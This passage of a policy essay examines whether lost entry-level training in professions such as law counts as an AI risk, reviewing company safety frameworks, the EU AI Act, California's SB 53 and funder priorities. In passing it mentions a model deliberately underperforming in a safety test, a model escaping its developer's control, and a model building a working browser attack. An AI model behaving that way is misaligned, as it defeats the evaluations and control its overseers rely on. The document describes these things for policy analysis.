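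Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work changed similarly, from manual labour to running and monitoring machines. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, though regulation should help.

They write that if AI is a normal technology, the harms in the meantime, including job losses, inequality and concentrated power, matter much more than catastrophes caused by AI systems. But they consider these social harms "unlikely to be existential". They also distinguish their concern, the current path of capitalism, from Kasirzadeh's scenario, which relies heavily on cyberattackers and similar threats.

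They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, had accepted their view of the labour market. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures fit slow adoption, but they also fit the early part of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete, so good wages today can't show which account is right.

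Economists who expect new tasks for people can point to the whole categories of work that have appeared over the past century. They also argue from comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $500 from an hour of computing time by designing drugs, or $50 by reviewing contracts. Nobody will use that hour for contracts, so a lawyer who does the same review for $40 still has a job, even if the AI is better at it. People can keep paid work as long as computing power is scarce enough to have more valuable uses.

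The same example shows the limits of the argument. If computers became so plentiful that an extra hour of computer time was worth only $5, the lawyer could charge no more than $5 for that review. She might still have work but not earn enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related worry from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable to humans. The hypothesis of relative disempowerment is about people's share of the economy, which could shrink towards zero even if wages stayed high.

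Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that history is a good guide to how AI will affect human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the thinking, whereas AI may learn new tasks as quickly as people can invent them. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* similarly objects that people turned to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if AI replaced that too.

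Much of this dispute depends on how many jobs will become like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few other tasks are like this, because speed seldom matters so much and people can use AI to extend their own abilities. If they are wrong about legal work, a lawyer who supervises an AI will eventually add nothing that a client would pay for. Otherwise, future lawyers will need enough expertise to direct and control AI, so losing the junior jobs where people gain it would be a more serious problem for the profession, though still not an existential one.

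### Votes, ownership and redistribution

People may not need work to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them. Shareholders receive income from companies without working there, and governments could give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Countries with large resource revenues also do not always neglect their people. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they predate it.

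Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that these would preserve people's influence. They illustrate the limits of ownership with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Giving voters more direct control might not help if AI had already changed what they believed and wanted.

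Neither side has a close precedent, because there has never been a democracy in which almost no one's work was necessary. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway still depends on its people's labour and taxes. The aristocrats lost influence to other humans, and their descendants kept the vote and usually a comfortable life. Timing may matter most, because people could use the economic influence they still have to secure legal rights and ownership before they lose it, but they would have to act before the danger was obvious.

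Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues, restricting what AI systems may own, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also want to measure the problem, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. They think nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but that it is still possible to intervene.

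### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that these accounts leave out the people who would fight back. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, he says, describe only feedback that makes matters worse, but workers might strike and voters might elect governments that restrict AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

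The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that people might not, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture spread from one to another. If voters used the state to protect human work, companies that gained from replacing people would use their growing wealth to turn the state and public opinion against that protection. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that decision-makers who resist the pressure to automate will eventually be displaced by those who don't. That is convincing for a single law firm but less so for a government, which can impose the same rule on every firm in the country, as professional regulators already do when they require supervised practice. Competition between countries is harder to control, but it matters more for armies and AI companies than for training local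 lawyers.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the framework assumes today's institutions respond to people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, ordinary people have less influence to lose to AI, but also fewer means of preventing that loss. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, doubt the predicted outcome, arguing that even very advanced AI does not promise a bureaucracy that can do without humans.

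Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the transition peaceful. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. A skill pipeline could fail in a similar way. If students believe that AI will soon replace lawyers, fewer will study law, and there may be too few lawyers even if the belief is false. The same belief could also lead a professional regulator to protect traineeships while enough experienced lawyers remain to teach.

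## How safety thresholds in company policies and laws leave slow harms out

Nobody knows whether lost expertise could become irreversible, but AI companies have to decide before each release which harms to test for. Several have published rules for this, and lawmakers have adopted parts of them. These rules mostly cover harm that one powerful model could do quickly, so nearly all of them leave out harms like a shortage of lawyers that takes ten years to appear.

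### How a threshold works

The developer picks a few kinds of severe harm and identifies the abilities a model would need to cause them. It then tests new models for those abilities and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found such thresholds in the policies of twelve developers.

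OpenAI's model Astra crossed a safety threshold in 2026. In tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this and other evidence put Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

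Under the same rules, a model's ability to do the work of every trainee lawyer in the world would not by itself cause any delay.

### The law firm's case, criterion by criterion

Three company policies are especially influential: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but two weeks later it still used the 2025 wording to classify Astra.

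The two main laws are the European Union's AI Act, which a voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail, and California's SB 53. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company policies like these served as a foundation for both laws.

The table applies their main criteria to the shortage of experienced lawyers that would follow if firms stopped training people.

| Rule | Criterion | Does the shortage meet it? |
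|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Plausible route from AI to severe harm | Yes, if many professions are affected |
| OpenAI | Measurable by testing models | No |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not in one profession, possibly in many |
| OpenAI | Not achievable with the tools of about 2021 | Probably, at this scale |
| OpenAI | Instantaneous or irremediable | No, on the most natural reading |
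| Anthropic | Among the most severe harms, such as existential threats | No |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm in one of its listed risk areas | No |
| EU AI Act | Specific to the most capable models | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market | Possibly, across many professions |
| EU AI Act | Can spread at scale | Yes |
| EU Code | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | No |
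| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| SB 53 | Arises from a single incident | No |
| SB 53 | Involves a listed type of model behaviour | No |

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability most closely: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It adds a risk to this list only if the risk meets five conditions.

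A slow harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's threshold if it affected enough professions. In the earlier example, a permanent 20% cut in entry eventually left a profession of 3,000 experts 600 short. If each missing person would have produced $200,000 a year more as an expert than in the job they took instead, the loss would be $120 million a year, far below the threshold. If the same thing happened across professions with three million experts in total, the loss would be $120 billion a year, and the total would pass $200 billion within two years. However, OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a period for adding up the damage or whether work that nobody did counts as damage.

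OpenAI's measurability requirement is a bigger problem. It calls for tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm. A test can show how well a model reviews contracts, but a model with the same score could affect training very differently from one profession to another. A profession whose regulator requires two years of supervised practice would go on training people, while one that leaves training to its firms might stop.

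The last condition requires either that people feel the harm immediately or that no feasible measure could repair it. The shortage of lawyers takes ten years to appear, and the profession could eventually rebuild. Even during the ten years that new trainees would need to qualify, firms could recruit from abroad or persuade partners to retire later, so the shortage probably isn't irremediable in OpenAI's sense.

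OpenAI also keeps a second list, of "research categories", for abilities that do not meet the five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. Some matter because they could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. A shortage of people who can check AI's work could do that too, but it does not fit the list because every entry is something a model can do, such as deliberately underperforming in a safety test.

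OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the framework no longer covers persuasion, which the company handles partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June also separates work from safety. It places "workforce and economic transition" under the heading of AI resilience, while the safety heading covers advanced models and young users.

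### Thresholds for replacing researchers

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind's policy covers misuse of its models for weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It also covers misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, and models that speed up AI research.

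Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for AI that could replace skilled workers, but those workers are the companies' own researchers. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

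A developer could write a similar threshold for when AI can replace trainee lawyers, and would probably find it easier to test. But the companies set their thresholds because faster AI research could produce dangerous models before anyone was ready for them. They can respond to that risk by tightening their own security and monitoring, but doing so would not get a law firm to hire trainees.

Google DeepMind's treatment of manipulation suggests that a harm's slowness can justify lighter duties instead of none. The company recommends security against theft of models that could change people's beliefs on a large scale, but advises against measures that would slow innovation substantially, partly because the harm would develop more slowly. In 2026 it added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Its framework mentions "structural risks" only as something that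 models capable of speeding up AI research might make worse.

### Systemic risk in European law

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

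Under the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, a shortage of experts across many professions could count as harm to society as a whole. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models. That is harder to satisfy, because a cheap model much less capable than the best ones may be good enough to review contracts. Still, Uuk and colleagues used the same definition when they listed damage to the economy as a systemic risk, so the Act doesn't clearly exclude a shortage of experts.

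The Code of Practice, whose final text appeared in July 2025, is narrower still. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) names the same four areas in its announcement of its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, also listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, but neither version included job losses on the compulsory list.

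Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society. The Act's preamble gives economic security as an example, so a company could include lost skill pipelines. However, under the Code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it could develop quickly or would be hard to reverse. The company is the first to judge whether a risk qualifies, and it has little reason to take on a duty that its competitors may avoid.

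The Act separately regulates high-risk uses, including AI that selects job applicants. These rules protect a graduate from unfair treatment when she applies for a traineeship, but they don't apply when the firm stops offering traineeships.

### California's single incident

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried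 out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

California's dollar threshold is hundreds of times lower than OpenAI's, but the state's law excludes the law firm's case more firmly. Even if California lowered the threshold to one dollar, the shortage would not qualify, because it is not an incident, a career that never began is not property, and the software did nothing on the law's list.

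### Why the rules take this form

Before releasing a model, a developer can test the model itself but not its effect on the labour market. Google DeepMind compares each new frontier model with its safety thresholds before most outside users get access. To do the same for legal traineeships, it would have to predict how thousands of law firms would bill, hire and compete over the next ten years, and how many lawyers society would need at the end of that period.

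Even if a developer knew the answer, it could not do much about it. To prevent an attack with a biological weapon, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who try to get round the refusal. But if a model refused to review contracts, the firms would buy a different one.

A legal duty also needs a responsible party and a point at which it begins. If Astra helped someone break into a power station, investigators could identify the model and ask what its developer had tested. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a town had too few lawyers in 2036, because investigators would have to consider dozens of software vendors, hundreds of firms and perhaps a regulator that never required supervised practice.

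The companies also want to keep their policies narrow. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. This is reasonable if someone else deals with the other risks.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It recommends handling harms differently depending on how they develop. If the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before release and set thresholds in advance. For effects that build up slowly and leave more time to intervene, it recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment. It gives employment and education as areas where long-term effects are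 gradually accumulating.

On this view, companies and lawmakers were right to leave lost traineeships out of the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. But leaving a harm out of release tests doesn't ensure that anyone monitors it, and none of these rules requires anyone to count trainees. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is especially severe for skill pipelines because conclusive data could take more than ten years to arrive.

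### When every model passes

Suppose ten companies sell models that review contracts equally well, and law firms respond by cutting 100 traineeships. If one company withdraws its model, the firms switch to another and the 100 traineeships are still gone, so no single model makes a difference even though the ten together caused the loss. If the loss is instead divided equally, each company is responsible for ten traineeships, far too few to concern any safety team, so all ten models would pass under either method.

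Some existing rules encourage developers to count only the risk that each release adds. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer uses it, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

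The problem also affects catastrophic risks. Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 because the overall risk depends on many developers, and a careful company that paused on its own might let less careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the total risk, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. The company also suggests that outside bodies should ultimately judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

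Testing models one at a time catches much of the danger from weapons, because a single stolen model could help someone make one. But no single model can close a profession's path from novice to expert if firms can easily replace it with another. The objection is right that the rules miss this harm, but stricter tests of each model would miss it too. Governments had a similar problem with smog, since no one car makes a city's air unhealthy, so they measured the air as well as setting limits for each car.

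### What a trigger for slow harm could measure

For skill pipelines, the equivalent of measuring air quality would be measuring the profession as a whole. The simplest measure compares the number of people who enter the profession each year with the number it needs. A profession that needs N experts, each working for L years after qualifying, must train about N/L people a year, so one that needs 3,000 experts with thirty-year careers must train about 100. A government could require an inquiry whenever entry stayed below 80% of the necessary number for two years.

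A government could wait two years before acting because the loss would be small. If entry fell to 70 a year, the profession would lose 60 future experts in that time, or 2% of the total. If the government waited ten years for the shortage to become visible, the profession would lose 300, or 10%. With a slow harm, a government has time to check whether a fall in hiring is temporary, but it would not have time for such checks with a model that could help start an epidemic.

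The weak point is N, because a fall to 70 entrants is no cause for alarm if AI halves the number of lawyers society needs. Someone would have to estimate that need at least ten years ahead and revise the estimate often. Practising lawyers should not make the estimate alone, because they may earn more if new lawyers are scarce.

Entry figures also miss trainees who have a job but learn little in it. A professional regulator could use planted-error tests to compare each cohort's unaided skill with that of earlier ones. Unfilled senior posts would be a later sign, appearing after much of the damage was done. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improving AI similarly combines an early sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, with a late one, several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

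A trigger might also require evidence that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Developers' usage records could help, since they show which tasks people hand over to AI, and some developers already use them for economic research. But economists still disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI, so a rule that required proof might never take effect. Whether proof is necessary depends on what the trigger sets off. A grant for trainees' wages could help a profession that is running short of experts whatever the cause, but a levy on AI companies would be hard to justify without proof that AI was responsible.

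## How researchers and funders rank it against other AI risks

The rules for releasing AI models don't cover lost traineeships. Whether anyone addresses that loss depends partly on what researchers choose to study and what funders will pay for.

### Ten papers out of 18,000

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) measured how much attention technical researchers give to different AI harms. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine learning and language technology conferences for keywords. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety. Only ten were about threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none were about deskilling.

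The keywords for deskilling were "deskill", "offload" and "skill degradation". A paper on how trainees learn could easily contain none of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard could not check thousands of results by hand, so they used narrower search terms and treat the counts as rough trends. The search found no papers on deskilling, so the subject is probably very rare at these conferences, though the search may have missed a few.

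They found much the same in company documents. They searched reports on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and read the matching passages. Developers had written about hate speech and discrimination from the start, and increasingly about cyberattacks and weapons, but very little about deskilling or addiction. The pattern did not change much at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critical work on AI.

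The count is less informative about skill pipelines than about deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard excluded socioeconomic risks, without meaning to play them down, so a paper on junior hiring would not have counted. Economists such as Ide and Garicano also publish elsewhere. The count does show that the people who build and test AI models seldom study how those models affect their users' skills.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons:

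- Companies have to obey the law, which covers matters such as discrimination and illegal content.
- They earn more from products that people trust and feel comfortable using.
- A hateful sentence is easy to identify, whereas a fading skill is not.
- Researchers need publications, so they favour problems where they can expect quick progress.
- Universities tend to follow the AI industry, which has more money and computing power and hires away much of the talent.

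They say this list rests heavily on their own perception, and they did not test it. The difficulty of identifying the harm seems most relevant to the law firm.

A topic does not deserve more attention just because it gets little. Researchers may neglect it because it is unimportant, or because people in another field are already dealing with it.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Funders influenced by effective altruism usually compare problems by three factors. Scale is how much harm a problem does, neglectedness is how few resources go to it, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the same factors, with "solvability" for tractability, and multiplies them, as it explains in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. A common way to write this is

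good per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

Suppose governments spend $10 billion a year on helping people into skilled work, while researchers spend $1 million on how lost skills affect the oversight of AI. Another $1 million would raise spending on skilled work by 0.01% but double spending on oversight. Even if the oversight problem were a hundred times smaller, the money would do a hundred times more good there, provided the same percentage increase solved the same share of either problem. That condition often fails, since a field can be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and the second million usually achieves less than the first.

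Longtermists, who consider helping future generations a key moral priority, give much more weight to permanent outcomes. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if all the people who might have lived later count too.

A shortage of lawyers that ends after twenty years counts for very little on this scale. But 80,000 Hours also offers a deliberately simplified figure of a million future generations. On that figure, a one-in-100,000 chance of a permanent loss matters ten times as much as a certain, equally bad loss lasting one generation. A longtermist's ranking of skill pipelines therefore depends almost entirely on whether their erosion could help to make a loss of human influence permanent. There is so little evidence on this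 that nobody can say whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten million, and the expected loss is a hundred times larger at the first figure than at the second.

The same multiplication applies to every other AI risk. Suppose advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing an extremely bad and permanent outcome, and lost skill pipelines have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one. The pipeline problem is then 5,000 times smaller. The 5% figure is close to the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites. 80,000 Hours also estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. If the two problems were equally tractable, those 1,000 people's work addressed the whole 5%, and only one person worked on pipelines, an extra person would still do five times more good by joining the 1,000.

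Someone who cares only about people alive today might not rank trainee lawyers high either. 80,000 Hours argues that money does about twenty times as much good for the world's poorest people as for poor people in the United States, because the world's poorest are about twenty times poorer. By that reasoning, traineeships at commercial law firms in rich countries are a weak cause for charity. Training doctors in poor countries would be a stronger one if AI turned out to threaten it.

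### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours now ranks three problems as the most pressing and nearly tied: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Unemployment and lost expertise are not on its list. It says many people think of job loss first, but argues that AI could have much stranger consequences well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk.

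The nearest entry on 80,000 Hours' list is gradual disempowerment. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) puts it among the "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours considers more speculative but possibly critical later. The organisation now says the right person could have even more impact by helping to pioneer such an issue than by working on one of the top three. For gradual disempowerment, that means studying why institutions serve people, which covers a shortage of lawyers only if the shortage makes people less able to influence those institutions.

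The advice also depends on who is asking. 80,000 Hours thinks it would make no sense for a great economist, who can probably apply economics to the most important problems, to drop everything and become a biologist. A labour economist could sensibly study lost skill pipelines even if a funder with only one grant to give should spend it on preventing pandemics.

### Who already pays for work on jobs

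Skill pipelines look far from neglected if one counts all government spending on employment and training. Concern about AI's effect on jobs is also growing. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures called in July 2026 for action on the social and economic disruption from AI. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

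AI companies and technology philanthropists also pay for research on work. Anthropic's *Economic Research* invites proposals on education, retraining and income support. One idea is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training programmes to test whether they could cope with a major disruption. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* offers funding for field experiments on AI in the workplace and includes worker displacement on its 2026 agenda. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* calls for better labour statistics. It describes research on which tasks AI could automate as useful but incomplete, and also calls for research on how tasks combine into jobs. That is close to the law firm's problem, since document review both serves clients and trains lawyers.

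Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has also put some money into labour questions, though not as safety work. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it expected to give $10–30 million to projects on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. Eligible topics included policies to help low- and middle-income countries adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets.

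All this counts against spending safety money on jobs in general, but the link between training and human oversight may be more neglected. Anthropic's agenda includes long-term pilots that would connect changes in education with later labour-market outcomes. Those outcomes could show whether graduates found work, but a well-paid graduate may still be unable to tell when an AI is wrong. Planted-error tests would measure that ability more directly and would cost very little compared with a national training scheme.

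AI developers may be able to address some of the problem themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant sometimes prompts the user to think before it gives an answer. They tried this by adding a short instruction to the model DeepSeek V3.2. When a user asked for a recipe, the model normally wrote a long answer at once, but with the instruction it replied with questions about what the user wanted. They tried only three examples and did not test whether anybody learned more. They also doubt that companies have a commercial reason to make their assistants more demanding. Even if the idea worked, it would help only trainees whom a firm had already hired.

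A shortage of grantmakers may limit safety work more than a shortage of money. The forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and vet projects for them. The post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so it may overstate the shortage. If the post is right, a study of trainee lawyers would compete with other safety projects mainly for grantmakers' time. A simple proposal from economists with a good record might take little time to vet.

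### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent ranking. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the 24 risk subdomains of Slattery and colleagues. The survey was a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

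For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

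The experts thought that if nothing changed, the worst harms would come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Inequality and unemployment were not in the top five. However, they were among only five risks that the experts still gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe with pragmatic efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic efforts |
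|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentrated power | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 7% |

Different people rated unemployment and AI with the wrong goals, so the results don't show that experts consider unemployment more dangerous. Each expert answered only within their own fields, and 66 of the 272 claimed expertise in inequality and employment. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They add that in long-range forecasting studies, domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. The bar for catastrophe is also fairly low for an economic harm, since a loss of $100 billion is about a third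 of one percent of what the United States produces in a year.

The survey is even less informative about skill pipelines. Its definition of inequality and unemployment covers automated jobs, worse jobs and exploitative relations between workers and employers, but not a later shortage of experts. The five-year period also ends in 2030, too early for such a shortage to appear, so even an expert who was certain it was coming should have left it out.

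All the experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentrated power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. They acknowledge that a sudden attack may be easier to picture on such a scale than a gradual social change. But they define overreliance mostly as misplaced trust and emotional dependence, so its eighth place doesn't show that the experts were worried about training.

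Saeri and colleagues' ranking covers only one of the three factors that funders want, and they did not ask how tractable each risk was. They also treat the size of a risk separately from who should deal with it. Although the panel held AI developers and governments most responsible for nearly every risk, Saeri and colleagues argue that model-level safeguards cannot resolve risks such as unemployment and concentrated power. They assign these to competition policy, labour protections and other governance rather than to developers' safety teams.

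Loss of expertise seldom comes up when people argue about AI and extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying AI safety. Only one argued that dependence on AI was an existential danger because it could irreversibly destroy civilisation's competence. These counts measure how common each argument was among those speakers, not how strong it is.

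### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. If they are right, ranking existential risk highly would hurt trainees even if research on jobs lost no funding.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured what people worried about. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, gives bias, misinformation and job loss as examples of present harms.

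This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. But survey respondents give up nothing by expressing both concerns, whereas ministers have limited time and funders have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and economic harms less visible.

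The argument about institutions also has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs it as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. The paper examines whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms. It acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well be a distraction, but notes that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

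For skill pipelines, the most useful test would be whether research on work lost money and official attention as catastrophic risks gained them. The new programmes at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation suggest that support for both areas can grow together, at least while AI companies are rich. They don't show how much research on work there would have been if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

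### Monitoring instead of emergency response

In their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao and colleagues set priorities by urgency as well as possible consequences, because a serious harm doesn't always need an emergency response. A harm is more urgent if it already happens often, spreads fast, and leaves little time to intervene. They combine the two measures into four typical situations and set no numerical thresholds.

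| Urgency | Possible consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly limited | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading |
| Lower, with effects that build up | Widespread | Monitor over the long term and adjust in good time |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Assess before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower | Limited and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

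They also sort risks into five categories: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, "social cognition and structural risks", and catastrophic and existential risks. They consider the first three the most pressing today. Their evidence includes a database of incidents and hazards reported in the media, which grew from about 2,700 records in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Such a count is more likely to include harms like fraud than slow ones.

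The law firm's problem belongs under social cognition and structural risks. This category is unusual because it combines employment, education, professional competence and the accumulation of knowledge, whereas most taxonomies separate jobs from skills. As evidence, Qiao and colleagues cite the Bank of Korea's figures on young workers and the Turkish classroom experiment with chatbots, but they do not add that fewer junior jobs could themselves leave people with less skill. They rate the current harm as limited but growing.

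For harms of this kind, they recommend tracking the effects on different occupations and groups, and using the results to adjust training, teaching and support for people who change jobs. This suits skill pipelines well, provided monitoring starts long before senior posts go unfilled.

Qiao and colleagues expect priorities to change as evidence accumulates. If hospitals found that doctors who had trained with AI from the start missed more of its dangerous mistakes, the same loss of training would also be a risk to critical systems. The case for dealing with it before hospitals deployed the next model would then be much stronger.

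## What labour policy can do and who should do it

Monitoring can show that a profession is training too few people, but it doesn't create traineeships. Governments can do that with instruments such as training grants and staffing rules. Much of what they are now considering would help only people who lose a job, which excludes law graduates whom no firm has hired.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

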